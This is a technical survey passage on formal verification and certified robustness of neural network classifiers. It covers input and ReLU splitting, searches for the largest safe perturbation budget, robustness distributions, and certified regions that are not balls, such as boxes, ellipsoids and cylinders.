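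Tighter neuron intervals are especially useful in ReLU splitting, because existing verifiers usually compute the intervals only once, at the start. Zhou and colleagues report that recomputing all the bounds can take 10 seconds per piece for a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons. Storing the neurons' linear bounds and re-evaluating them on the smaller box takes 0.3 seconds.

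### What clipping saves

Zhou and colleagues tested input splitting on three benchmarks from the verifier competition: controllers with stability conditions (lsnc), aircraft collision-avoidance networks (ACAS Xu) and networks used as components of computer systems (nn4sys). A subproblem is one piece of the input set. In the rows for relaxed clipping, splitting comes before clipping, as described above.

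| Benchmark | Method | Subproblems, millions | Reduction | Seconds | Properties verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | No clipping | 142.3 | | 115 | 40 |
| lsnc | Relaxed | 66.4 | 53% | 98 | 40 |
| lsnc | Complete | 5.3 | 96% | 84 | 40 |
| ACAS Xu | No clipping | 7.2 | | 281 | 138 |
| ACAS Xu | Relaxed | 2.6 | 64% | 150 | 139 |
| ACAS Xu | Complete | 1.5 | 79% | 169 | 139 |
| nn4sys | No clipping | 4.4 | | 1,581 | 194 |
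| nn4sys | Relaxed | 2.3 | 48% | 1,166 | 194 |
| nn4sys | Complete | 2.1 | 52% | 2,846 | 194 |

Reducing the number of subproblems does not always make a proof faster. On lsnc, complete clipping removes 96% of the subproblems but only 27% of the time. On nn4sys, it takes more than twice as long as relaxed clipping, because each subproblem takes longer and it hardly reduces their number. The comparison with no clipping is also less certain for time than for subproblems, because Zhou and colleagues mark the no-clipping results as coming from the 2024 competition report, and those times may have been measured on different hardware.

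On these benchmarks, clipping adds only one verified property, but it matters more for harder problems. Zhou and colleagues also gave α,β-CROWN three days to prove that a neural controller stabilises a simulated quadrotor over a large range of states. It ran out of time without clipping, but finished in about 58 hours with relaxed clipping and about 22 hours with complete clipping. For an even larger range, it finished only with complete clipping, after 29 hours.

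Clipping gives smaller but consistent gains with ReLU splitting on image classifiers. The table shows results on the same hardware, with and without clipping, for β-CROWN, the ReLU-splitting method in α,β-CROWN. BICCOS is an extension that learns additional constraints during the search.

| Properties verified | oval22 | CIFAR-10 ResNet | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 20 | 60 | 119 | 135 |
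| β-CROWN with clipping | 22 | 63 | 126 | 140 |
| BICCOS | 25 | 63 | 121 | 138 |
| BICCOS with clipping | 27 | 64 | 131 | 144 |
| Most that could be verified | 29 | 72 | 168 | 157 |

Even the best combination leaves up to 37 robust CIFAR-100 properties without a proof.

### Extending a proof outwards from the original image

Input splitting can work for images when the attacker cannot change pixels independently. A change in brightness or hue affects every pixel, but a single number determines it. The allowed images therefore form a curve, which a verifier only has to cut into short enough pieces. *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, 2022) presents VeeP, which verifies these pieces in order, starting at the original image.

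The difficulty is to choose the length of the next piece. Halving wastes time on pieces that are too long to prove. Equal pieces may be too long in one part of the curve and needlessly short in another. VeeP predicts a good length δ from two curves, which it fits to the results of its last few runs:

- The certifier's lower bound on the margin follows roughly α + β·exp(γδ).
- The length proved per second follows roughly a·δ·exp(−bδ), because the certifier takes longer on larger pieces.

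VeeP picks the length with the highest predicted speed among those with a positive predicted bound. The fit also uses data from failed runs. In one example, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen brighten an ImageNet photograph by up to 0.2. The first two lengths are preset at 0.0001 and 0.001, and VeeP predicts 0.0028 for the third. If a piece fails, VeeP tries a shorter one. It stops when it reaches the target or when a piece of the minimum length fails. A bad prediction slows VeeP down but cannot produce a false proof, because the certifier checks every piece.

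Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen compared three ways of splitting, with a limit of 90 minutes per neighbourhood. The features were brightness, contrast, hue, saturation and lightness. The second column gives the average proved range as a share of the largest range that could be certified.

| Splitting method | Share proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| VeeP | 96% | 29 minutes |
| Branch and bound | 74% | 54 minutes |
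| Equal pieces | 73% | 62 minutes |

Without a time limit, VeeP was 4.4 times as fast as branch and bound and 10.2 times as fast as splitting into equal pieces. It took 1.2 times as long as an ideal method given the best length of every piece in advance.

VeeP's order also makes an unfinished run useful. The proved pieces extend from the original image without gaps, so their total length at any moment is a certified radius for that feature. The network may still be robust beyond the proved range. When VeeP can't prove a piece of the minimum length, it treats that piece as containing a counterexample, but a loose bound could cause the same failure.

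With two features, the proved pieces are squares that can together form an irregular shape. VeeP then reports a rectangle that fits inside that shape. At one point in an example with brightness and contrast, the rectangle measures 0.08 by 0.065, although some of the proved squares extend to a contrast of 0.067.

### Splitting attacks on a few pixels

Some attackers change only a few pixels but may set them to any permitted value. The budget ε, called an ℓ0 budget, is the number of pixels they may change. For a 28 × 28 image and ε = 5, there are about 2.4 × 10¹² sets of five pixels, too many to check one at a time. A linear bound can cover them all in one pass by adding up the damage from the five most harmful pixels, but it is usually too loose for larger budgets.

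Earlier verifiers group the sets with covering designs. A covering design is a collection of larger sets, called blocks, chosen so that every set of ε pixels lies inside at least one block. For example, the blocks {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} contain all six pairs from the pixels 1, 3, 7 and 8. If the network is robust when all the pixels in a block can change freely, it is robust for every smaller set inside the block. The verifier CALZONE tries to prove robustness for each block and, where the proof fails, divides the block into smaller ones with another covering design. If the proof fails for a block of exactly ε pixels, CALZONE passes the block to a mixed-integer solver. Its successor CoVerD allows blocks of different sizes. A later version of CoVerD lets only ε pixels in a block change at once, which gives tighter bounds.

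Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUSBRANCH*, extend this approach so that the verifier can also start from the whole ball. Each piece has a focus set S and a level l, and it contains every attack that changes at most ε pixels in total and at most ε − l pixels outside S. With an empty S and l = 0, the piece is the whole ball. With l = ε, all the changed pixels must lie in S, as in a CoVerD block. FocusBranch splits a failed piece in one of two ways:

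- If S has more than l pixels, a covering design replaces it with smaller focus sets that together contain every set of l pixels from S.
- If S has exactly l pixels and l is below ε, each new piece adds one pixel to S and raises the level by one. With eight pixels in the image, the piece with S = {1, 3} and l = 2 becomes six pieces, one for each remaining pixel.

The certifier minimizes the linear bound on a piece by taking the l most harmful pixels in S, then the ε − l most harmful of all the remaining pixels. Suppose ε is 4 and the four most harmful pixels in the image are 2, 4, 5 and 6. If S = {1, 3, 7, 8} and l = 2, the attacker can use only two of those four and must take the other two from S, which reduces the total damage and tightens the bound. Before the search, FocusBranch samples pieces at each level, estimates how often and how quickly it can prove them, and starts at the level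 with the shortest predicted running time.

Deng and colleagues compared the methods at ε = 5 on 740 cases for which no attack had found a counterexample. FocusBranch proved 641 of them, the later version of CoVerD proved 375, and CoVerD proved 100. The time limit was 30 minutes per case, while CoVerD's developers had allowed five hours. Part of FocusBranch's gain comes from processing pieces in parallel batches, which the later version of CoVerD cannot do. Deng and colleagues credit batching for the improvement on convolutional networks, where FocusBranch seldom starts below the highest level. To measure the effect of splitting, they tested FocusBranch on 70 cases from one fully connected network. It proved 61 with both kinds of split, 56 with covering designs alone and 49 with only the one-pixel steps. The share of cases proved falls from 99% at ε = 4 to 57% at ε = 6.

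### What the tools return when time runs out

α,β-CROWN reports one of three statuses: "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". An unfinished proof counts as inconclusive whether it covers almost nothing or almost the whole ball. In the procedure that Li and colleagues describe, only failed pieces go back on the list, and the proved ones disappear. Clip-and-Verify does the same. It filters out each proved piece, keeps the others with their linear bounds, and returns "Unknown" if any remain at the end.

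In the running example at ε = 3, suppose ordinary branch and bound proves [−3, 0] but runs out of time before bounding [0, 3]. It returns "unknown", although it has proved half of the ball.

Benchmark tables omit this information too. For ACAS Xu, Zhou and colleagues list 137 verified properties for PyRAT and 134 for Marabou, two other verifiers. A property that a tool had almost finished proving adds nothing to these totals. The times in the table also cover only verified properties, so they exclude time spent on unfinished proofs.

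Saving the partial proof would take little extra work, because the verifier still has the list of unproved pieces when it stops. It has proved the rest of the ball, except for any pieces it was still processing, which would also have to be saved. A tool could write all of these pieces to a file along with the verdict, and a user could then continue the proof later or measure its coverage. α,β-CROWN treats each rival class as a separate problem, so an input belongs to the certified subset only if it lies outside the unproved pieces for every rival.

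With input splitting, the list consists of boxes, and a user can check an input by comparing its coordinates with the boxes' edges. With ReLU splitting, each piece is a list of neuron signs, so the user would run the network on the input and check whether its signs match any unproved piece. Pieces can overlap, as they do in FocusBranch, so one attack may belong to both a proved and an unproved piece. The saved list would then include some attacks that the verifier has already proved safe, but it would never omit an unproved one.

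## Searching for the largest safe budget with a complete verifier

A search with a complete verifier is meant to find the true robust radius, whereas a one-pass search can at best find the largest budget that its certifier can prove safe. The search runs the verifier on the same input at one budget after another, which is a common practice. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) gives as one example *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024), a case study of an image classifier that Airbus is developing.

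### Three possible results

A run at budget ε can end in three ways:

- A proof raises the lower end of the search interval to ε.
- A counterexample lowers the upper end to its own distance from the original input. This distance can be well below ε, because the counterexample may lie anywhere in the ball.
- A timeout moves neither end.

The true robust radius always lies between the two ends of the search interval. In the following invented trace, an attack has already found a counterexample at distance 0.08, so the search starts from [0, 0.08].

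| Test | Budget | Result | Interval afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | proof | [0.04, 0.08] |
| 2 | 0.06 | counterexample at distance 0.056 | [0.04, 0.056] |
| 3 | 0.048 | timeout | [0.04, 0.056] |

A user who stops here knows that the true radius is between 0.04 and 0.056. If the search had treated the timeout as a counterexample, it would have reported [0.04, 0.048], which would be wrong if the true radius were 0.05. Treating the timeout as a proof would be worse, because the user would rely on an unproved radius of 0.048.

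### Where to test after a timeout

Timeouts are most common near the true radius. *QVIP* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured this on quantized networks, which compute with small integers instead of real numbers. Its verifier had two hours per image on an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons and 6-bit weights. The radius is the largest allowed change to a pixel on a 0–255 scale, and each column uses a different set of 94 to 100 images.

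| Radius | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images decided | 97% | 88% | 61% | 28% | 69% | 92% |

Verification is easier at small radii, where most images are robust and proofs are simple, and at large radii, where counterexamples are plentiful. In between, the margin comes close to zero without clearly crossing it, so the verifier has to split the ball into many pieces. The success rate doesn't rise again at large radii if an attack has already removed the easy counterexamples. Deng and colleagues preselected their cases this way, and FocusBranch's success rate only fell as the radius grew.

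Binary search therefore moves towards the hardest budgets, and the last digits of the radius take the most time. Elsaleh and colleagues' search responds to a timeout by moving away from the middle of the interval. If w is the interval's width, the search proceeds as follows:

1. Test the midpoint.
2. After a timeout, test the point w/4 above the lower end, where a proof is more likely.
3. After another timeout, test the point w/4 below the upper end, where a counterexample is more likely.
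4. If that also times out, repeat the last two steps with w/8, then w/16, and so on.
5. After any proof or counterexample, update the interval and return to the first step.

In the invented trace, w is 0.016 after the third test, so as long as the tests keep timing out, the next budgets would be 0.044, 0.052, 0.042 and 0.054. The search stops when the interval is narrower than the required precision or the total time runs out. If the verifier cannot decide any budget between 0.045 and 0.051, the final interval will be at least 0.006 wide, however long the search runs.

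When a complete verifier times out at one budget, it is reasonable to test a larger one, even if the user hopes for a proof. In an earlier example, CROWN failed at a budget of 1.3 but succeeded at 1.5, and a complete verifier built on such bounds may also finish sooner at the larger budget.

### What carries over from one budget to another

In the version of the running example where a third neuron subtracts 10 · ReLU(x − 1.2) from the margin, the true robust radius is 1.3. Suppose the verifier runs at ε = 3 and first examines the inputs that leave the third neuron off. Their margin is at least 1, so it proves this piece safe. It then examines the inputs that switch the neuron on and finds a counterexample at x = 2, where the margin is −7.

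Every later test uses a budget below 2. The first piece remains safe in all of them because a smaller ball contains no new inputs. At ε = 1.5, the verifier can skip every input that leaves the third neuron off and examine only the interval from 1.2 to 1.5.

The reverse does not hold, because the same neuron state can cover more inputs at a larger budget. At ε = 1.25, the third neuron is on only between 1.2 and 1.25, where the margin is at least 0.5, so the verifier can prove that piece safe. At ε = 1.5, the piece with the same neuron state also contains x = 1.4, where the margin is −1. This larger piece is not safe, although the inputs that the verifier proved safe at ε = 1.25 still are.

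| Result of a run at ε | At a smaller budget | At a larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Proof for the whole ball | proves the smaller ball | proves only the inner part of the larger ball |
| Counterexample at distance r | rules out a proof for budgets of r or more | rules out a proof |
| Proof for a combination of neuron states | still holds | may fail, because new inputs can have the same states |
| Neuron intervals and linear bounds | still hold, but fresh ones may be tighter | may fail |

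After the verifier proves a budget of 1.25 safe, a test at 1.5 in principle has to cover only the shell between the two balls. With one input, the shell consists of two short intervals. With 784 pixels and the ℓ∞ norm, covering it takes 1,568 boxes, two per pixel, because each pixel can leave the inner ball by increasing or decreasing. Each box is thin along one pixel and has the full width along the other 783, so its bounds are hardly tighter than those for the whole ball.

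Under these rules, later runs can reuse work only from runs that failed to prove their ball. After a proof, the search tests only larger budgets, so the neuron combinations from that run are of no further use. After a counterexample, it tests only smaller budgets, and everything the verifier proved before finding the counterexample carries over. After a timeout, the proved combinations carry over to tests below the failed budget but not to tests above it.

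Starting high and working down would allow the most reuse, but small downward steps need too many tests. Going from 0.08 to 0.05 in steps of 0.001 takes 30 tests, while bisecting [0, 0.08] to the same precision takes seven if none times out. Bisection with reuse is a compromise because it takes fewer tests but can reuse work only from larger budgets. In the invented trace, the test at 0.048 can use what the verifier proved at 0.06 but not what it proved at 0.04. A fourth test at 0.044 can use the work from both 0.06 and 0.048, even though the latter test timed out.

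A failed run at a large ε is more useful the more pieces it proved before stopping, because each of those proofs also holds at every smaller budget. A run that finds a counterexample within seconds has probably proved few pieces, while one that times out after an hour may have proved thousands.

### Learned conflicts

Elsaleh and colleagues add this reuse to ReLU splitting. Whenever the verifier proves a piece, it records that piece's neuron states as a conflict, which is a set of states that no counterexample in the ball can have at the same time. Either no input in the ball produces those states together, or the network correctly classifies every input that does.

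A later run on the same network may inherit a conflict from an earlier run if its sets of allowed inputs and undesired outputs are subsets of the earlier run's. Any counterexample in the later run with the conflicting states would also be a counterexample in the earlier run with the same states, which contradicts the conflict. For balls around the same input, a run may therefore inherit conflicts only from runs at larger budgets.

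The verifier passes the inherited conflicts to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses. Each conflict becomes the clause "at least one of these states is different". Suppose the conflicts are {A on, B on} and {A on, B off, C on}. When the verifier switches A on, the first conflict forces B off, and the second then forces C off. The verifier adds both states as constraints, which tightens its bounds. If {A on, C off} is also a conflict, the clauses can't all be satisfied with A on, so the verifier drops the piece without splitting it further.

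The method records all the splitting decisions that led to a piece, including any that the proof did not need, which makes conflicts weaker than they could be. A conflict of ten neuron states excludes one in 1,024 combinations of those neurons' states. If only three of the ten matter, a conflict containing just those three would exclude one in eight. Elsaleh and colleagues leave the search for minimal conflicts to future work because it would need extra analysis.

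They built the method into the verifier Marabou and compared it with Marabou without reuse. The task was to find the robust radius of each of 1,000 MNIST test images to a precision of 0.001 for a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons.

| | Without reuse | With reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per image | 315.6 seconds | 233.5 seconds |
| Radii found within the time limit | 160 | 185 |
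| Conflicts recorded per image | | 107.4 |
| Times that inherited conflicts removed a piece or fixed a neuron, per image | | 8.2 |

The speed-up is 1.35, and 25 more images get a radius, but more than 800 of the 1,000 still do not. Most conflicts seem to have no effect on later runs, but the few that have an effect can save much time, because dropping a piece early in the search also removes all the pieces the verifier would have split it into.

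Reuse helped more in a second task, where each run covered half of the box that an earlier run had failed to finish. Each new box lies inside the earlier one, so the new run inherits all the earlier run's conflicts. On 491 problems that arose in training a neural network to certify a spacecraft docking controller, the average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a speed-up of 1.92. The two tasks also used different networks and properties, so the nesting may not explain all of the difference in speed-up.

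### An exact maximum for quantized networks

With real-valued inputs, a search can narrow the interval around the true radius but usually cannot determine it exactly, since there are always more radii between the two ends. Quantized networks avoid this problem because their inputs are discrete. If pixels are integers from 0 to 255, an ℓ∞ ball of radius 17.6 contains the same images as one of radius 17, so only whole-number radii matter. The search can stop once the verifier has proved radius r safe and found a counterexample at r + 1.

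QVIP searches in two stages, first for a range and then within it:

1. Test radius 1. If there is a counterexample, return 0.
2. Test a starting radius chosen by the user. While the network is robust, raise the radius by a fixed step.
3. Once a test finds a counterexample, bisect between that radius and the last one proved.
4. When the two ends are 1 apart, return the lower one.

Suppose the largest safe radius is 17 and the starting radius and step are both 10. QVIP proves that radii 1 and 10 are safe and finds a counterexample at 20. It then proves 15 and 17 safe, finds a counterexample at 18, and returns 17 after six tests. The first stage avoids starting the verifier at very large radii, but a badly chosen step can add many tests.

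For each test, QVIP writes the network as an integer linear program. A quantized neuron rounds its weighted sum and limits the result to a fixed range, so it has finitely many possible outputs. The program has one 0-or-1 variable for each of these outputs, and interval bounds remove the outputs that cannot occur in the ball. Zhang and colleagues also tried having the solver maximise the radius directly, but this worked only on small networks.

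They note that binary search gives the exact maximum for ordinary networks only if the radii are restricted to fixed-point values (multiples of some smallest step). If the inputs remain real-valued, the search returns the largest safe multiple, and the true robust radius is at most one step above it. For a quantized network, the search is exact because there are no values between multiples.

An exact answer still requires every decisive test to finish. QVIP had two hours per image for the whole search, on MNIST networks with one hidden layer of 64 neurons. It found the largest safe budget for 68 of 100 images with 6-bit weights and for 59 with 4-bit weights. The budgets it found averaged 9 for the 6-bit network and 5 for the 4-bit network. These averages exclude the unsolved images, which may differ between the two networks, so the comparison is rough. The results apply only to the quantized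 networks, because quantization can make a robust network vulnerable or the reverse.

### How robust radii are distributed over images

Running the search on many images shows how a network's robustness varies from image to image. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) did this for 12 ordinarily trained, fully connected MNIST networks. For each network, they used up to 100 training images and 100 test images, all of which the network classified correctly.

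The distributions show differences between networks that a comparison at a single budget can miss. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.012, one network was robust on 100% of the training images and another on 93%. At 0.04, the first was robust on 49% and the second on 66%, so a user who compared them only at 0.012 would have chosen the network that is less robust at 0.04.

Bosman and colleagues tested a grid of 200 budgets from 0.001 to 0.399, with a limit of one hour per test. If all tests finish, ordinary binary search needs at most eight of them to find the largest safe budget on this grid. With timeouts and memory errors, it needed 12.7 tests on average and 74 in the worst case.

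To reduce waiting time, they tested k budgets at once, spaced evenly over the interval. A proof at one budget also covers all smaller budgets, and a counterexample also rules out all larger ones, so the search can cancel those runs. The averages are per training image and network.

| Budgets tested at once | Tests | Elapsed time, seconds | Processor time, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7 | 9,781 | 10,162 |
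| 2 | 11.8 | 6,717 | 12,750 |
| 4 | 18.3 | 5,574 | 19,582 |
| 8 | 28.5 | 4,433 | 27,234 |
| 16 | 22.5 | 5,878 | 15,657 |

Running two tests at once cut the elapsed time by almost a third but increased the processor time by a quarter. Running sixteen at once was slower than running eight, probably because each test had less memory. All five settings found the same radii. Parallel testing could also be combined with learned conflicts, since a test at a larger budget could pass its conflicts to one at a smaller budget while both are running.

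The verifier sometimes fails to finish its tests of budgets between the largest one proved safe and the smallest one with a counterexample. Bosman and colleagues then record the largest proved budget as the radius, which never overstates an image's robustness. They call the distance between the two budgets the verification gap. For these 12 networks, unfinished tests widened the gap for only 61 of 2,301 combinations of network and image. For the others, the gap was one grid step of 0.002.

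Keeping both ends of each image's interval also gives upper and lower bounds on the share of images that are robust at a given budget. The image in the invented trace, with the interval [0.04, 0.056], is robust at 0.03 and not robust at 0.06. At 0.05 it could be either, so it counts towards the upper bound but not the lower one. Leaving out images with timeouts would bias the share towards images that are easy to verify.

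For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test did not reject a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the radius follows a bell curve. Bosman and colleagues suggest that users could therefore estimate a network's robustness from a small number of images. But a test on about 100 images can miss moderate deviations, especially among the smallest radii, where there are few images to fit the curve to. The radii for most adversarially trained networks also did not fit a log-normal distribution. For some networks trained on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, complete verification took too long to give precise distributions.

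The same image can have very different radii in different networks. On the test images, the average rank correlation between two networks' radii was 0.39, where 1 means both networks rank the images identically. A distribution measured on one network is therefore a weak guide to which images are vulnerable in another. *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*, by Bosman, Münz and colleagues, uses such distributions to look for differences between the classes of a single network.

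Radii may also help to detect attacks. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) reports that ordinary MNIST images have much larger exact radii than adversarial examples, and proposes rejecting any input whose radius is below a threshold. Many attacks stop just past the decision boundary, so the images they produce have small radii. An attacker can weaken this defence by moving farther past the boundary. In the same experiments, a one-step attack with a budget of 0.1 produced images with significantly larger radii than the same attack at 0.05. Exact radii also take too long to compute at runtime, so a practical filter would need a faster lower bound, which could reject valid inputs whose bounds are loose.

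## Certifying regions that are not balls

A ball around the original input reaches equally far in every direction, so the nearest counterexample limits its certified radius. If a small change to one feature can change the network's prediction, the radius is small even when large changes to all the other features leave the prediction the same.

Take a classifier with two features, an original input of (0, 0) and two rival classes. Its margins are 1 − 5x₁ over the first rival and 4 − 5x₂ over the second, so the prediction holds wherever x₁ < 0.2 and x₂ < 0.8. The largest safe square around the input extends 0.2 in each direction and has an area of 0.16. A rectangle that extends 0.2 along x₁ and 0.8 along x₂ is just as safe. It contains the square and has an area of 0.64, four times as much. (Both regions exclude their edges.)

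The rectangle and the square have the same certified radius, 0.2. At ε = 0.5, an attacker can still pick x₁ = 0.3. The rectangle helps against an attacker whose limits differ from feature to feature. If the features come from two sensors with errors of at most 0.15 and 0.7, certifying the rectangle proves every possible reading safe, but certifying the square does not.

### A separate tolerance for each feature

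Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019), in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, look for the largest safe box around an input. Feature j may change by up to ε_j in either direction, and the box's volume is proportional to the product of these tolerances. Maximising the product is the same as solving

minimise −Σ log ε_j, subject to (correct score) − (rival score) ≥ δ for every rival and every input in the box,

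where δ is a small positive constant. If all the tolerances have to be equal, this becomes the ordinary search for the largest budget.

The solver replaces the exact scores with bounds. For each rival i, it computes v_i by subtracting the upper bound on the rival's score and δ from the lower bound on the correct class's score. The constraint becomes v_i ≥ 0. These bounds are usually looser than PEC's bound on the difference between the two scores.

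Binary search works for a single tolerance but not for 784 of them. The solver therefore follows the gradient of the bounds with respect to the tolerances, using the augmented Lagrangian method:

1. Start with a small box and set a multiplier λ_i to 0 for each rival.
2. Use gradient descent to minimise −Σ log ε_j + Σ λ_i(v_i − y_i) + (ρ/2) Σ (v_i − y_i)². Here y_i = max(0, v_i + λ_i/ρ), and ρ sets the strength of the penalty for breaking a constraint.
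3. Add ρ(v_i − y_i) to each λ_i, which raises the penalty for constraints that the box still breaks. Repeat the second step for a fixed number of rounds.
4. Multiply all the tolerances by 0.99 until every v_i ≥ 0.

The last step makes the result a proof, because the bounds must hold for the final box however well the optimiser did.

The table shows average tolerances on test images. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and SVHN contains photographed house numbers. Pixel values range from −1 to 1, so a tolerance of 0.1 equals 0.05 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. Each network has three hidden layers, with 300 neurons per layer for MNIST and 1,024 for the others.

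| Dataset | Training | Equal tolerances | Separate tolerances, geometric mean | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ordinary | 0.0309 | 0.0350 | 1.13 |
| MNIST | adversarial | 0.0507 | 0.1404 | 2.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ordinary | 0.0134 | 0.0141 | 1.05 |
| Fashion-MNIST | adversarial | 0.0208 | 0.0306 | 1.47 |
| SVHN | ordinary | 0.0022 | 0.0072 | 3.27 |
| SVHN | adversarial | 0.0054 | 0.0281 | 5.20 |

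Adversarially trained networks gain more in every case. On one MNIST image, the adversarially trained network tolerates changes of up to 0.4 in some pixels, four times the budget used in training. Liu, Tomioka and Cevher infer that such networks rely on fewer features.

A larger geometric mean does not guarantee that every tolerance has grown. Suppose the only rival has margin 1 − 5x₁ − x₂. The largest safe square extends 1/6 in each direction, while the rectangle with the largest area extends 0.1 along x₁ and 0.5 along x₂. The rectangle has 1.8 times the square's area, but it proves robustness only up to ε = 0.1 instead of 1/6. To enlarge the region without losing any of the ball, a user has to require that no ε_j fall below the best equal tolerance. With this margin, the square is the only safe region that meets the requirement, because its corner already touches the line where the classes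 tie.

The tolerances also show which pixels matter to the network. For a network that separates the digits 1 and 7, adversarial training gives small tolerances around the horizontal stroke that only a 7 has. After ordinary training, the map of tolerances looks like noise.

### Different tolerances in the two directions

In a centred box, each feature can rise exactly as far as it can fall. Li, Ji and colleagues remove this restriction in *Towards Certifying the Asymmetric Robustness for Neural Networks*. Their tool, Amoeba, gives each feature one tolerance a_j for decreases and another b_j for increases, and minimises −Σ log(a_j + b_j) with the same kind of solver. This shape is useful when an attacker can push features further in one direction than the other, for example when they can shine a light on a scene but cannot darken it.

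In the example with two rivals, suppose both features must stay between −1 and 1. Decreases are always harmless, so the asymmetric box runs from −1 to 0.2 along x₁ and from −1 to 0.8 along x₂. Its area is 2.16, which is 13.5 times the area of the square.

Amoeba's objective can lead to a box with the original input on its edge, which the centred version rules out. The centred version's term −log ε_j grows without limit as a tolerance shrinks to 0, but Amoeba's term −log(a_j + b_j) stays finite if only one side shrinks. For example, with the margin 1 − 5x₁ − x₂ and the same limits on the features, the asymmetric box with the largest area runs from −1 to 0 along x₁ and from −1 to 1 along x₂. The original input lies on its edge, so the box contains no ball around the input, and an attacker who raises x₁ even slightly leaves the certified region.

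On an ordinarily trained Fashion-MNIST network, the geometric mean of Amoeba's box widths was 1.41 times that of boxes with equal tolerances and 1.33 times that of boxes with separate symmetric tolerances. Amoeba took an average of 1.53 seconds per image, compared with 1.23 seconds for equal tolerances and 1.43 seconds for separate symmetric ones. The difference in time was largest on an SVHN network, where Amoeba took 4.79 seconds and the other two methods took 2.63 and 4.01 seconds.

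Amoeba's results also cast doubt on an earlier finding. Liu, Tomioka and Cevher measured an average cosine similarity of 0.996 between the tolerances of different images in one adversarially trained MNIST network, and proposed using their shared shape to measure how robust each feature is. Li, Ji and colleagues object that the largest tolerances dominate the cosine, while boxes differ mainly where tolerances are small. They instead use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much one map of tolerances must change to become another. For an adversarially trained convolutional network, the average distance between two images' boxes was 0.057, larger than the 0.045 between MNIST images of different digits.

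### Ellipsoids from uneven noise

Standard randomized smoothing adds equally strong noise to every feature and certifies an ℓ2 ball for the smoothed classifier. Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *ANCER*, let the noise have a different standard deviation σ_j for each feature. Dividing each feature by its σ_j reduces this to the standard case, so the certified region is an ellipsoid, the set of all changes δ with

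√(Σ (δ_j/σ_j)²) ≤ r, where r = ½(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here p_A and p_B are the smoothed classifier's scores for the top two classes. The ellipsoid extends r·σ_j along feature j, so the largest ball inside it has radius r·min σ_j. To compare sizes, ANCER uses a proxy radius, r times the geometric mean of the σ_j, which is the radius of a ball with the same volume. With σ₁ = 0.1, σ₂ = 0.4 and r = 2, the ellipse extends 0.2 and 0.8, and its proxy radius is 0.4. An attacker may succeed with a change of just over 0.2 to the first feature. The ellipse matches a threat model that weights a change to the first feature four times as heavily as the same change to the second.

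For each image, ANCER first finds the single noise level that certifies the largest ball. It then adjusts the separate σ_j to maximise the proxy radius, subject to r·min σ_j being at least the ball's radius. If this constraint holds, the certified ellipsoid contains the whole ball. In practice, ANCER solves a relaxed version of this problem.

The table gives average ℓ2 radii and proxy radii for networks trained by a standard smoothing method, and the average certification time per image.

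| Dataset | Noise | Average radius | Average proxy radius | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | same for all images | 0.722 | 0.722 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | one level chosen per image | 1.117 | 1.117 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ANCER | 1.449 | 1.772 | 2.7 |
| ImageNet | same for all images | 1.098 | 1.098 | 109.5 |
| ImageNet | one level chosen per image | 1.234 | 1.234 | 136.0 |
| ImageNet | ANCER | 1.810 | 1.981 | 147.0 |

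Much of ANCER's gain is in the ordinary radius. On ImageNet, the average proxy radius is only 9% larger than the average radius of the ball inside the ellipsoid.

Choosing the noise separately for each image creates a problem with the proof. The certificate for an image covers a classifier that uses that image's noise levels everywhere, but a perturbed image would get its own noise levels and therefore a different classifier. ANCER therefore keeps a memory of the inputs it has certified, and in the reported results it abstains when two certified regions overlap. The time for each new input then grows with the memory, and the answer can depend on the order in which inputs arrive. Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, object that this makes it unclear which classifier the certificate describes, and note that the certificates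 are invalid without the memory.

Changing the noise can also invalidate the radius formula. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) studies systems that discard some noisy copies and count votes only among the rest. The formula still holds when a system discards copies with pixels outside their permitted range, because the permitted images form a convex set. It may fail when the system discards copies on which the classifier is unsure. In one of the paper's examples, the formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the prediction changes at a distance of 0.1.

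### Removing directions that carry little information

Pfrommer and colleagues change the classifier so that it ignores most directions. They compute the principal components of the training images, which are the directions in which the images vary most, and keep the first p of them. The system projects each image onto these components, adds noise to the p resulting numbers, and rebuilds an image for the network to classify. If smoothing certifies a radius R for the p numbers, every change δ with

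‖Uᵀδ‖₂ ≤ R

is safe, where the columns of U are the components that the system keeps. A change that is perpendicular to all of them has no effect on the prediction, however large it is. The certified region is therefore a cylinder with no ends. With two features and a classifier that keeps only the first, it is the strip where x₁ changes by at most R.

The cylinder is suited to defending against an attacker who hides perturbations in directions where natural images hardly vary. Pfrommer and colleagues tested such an attack on unprotected classifiers by restricting PGD to low-variance components. With roughly four times the ℓ∞ budget, the restricted attack succeeded about as often as ordinary PGD.

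The cylinder's length does not strengthen the guarantee against an attacker with an ordinary ℓ2 budget. A change along a component the system keeps exits the certified region at distance R, so the largest ball inside the cylinder has radius R. On CIFAR-10, these radii were similar to those of standard smoothing.

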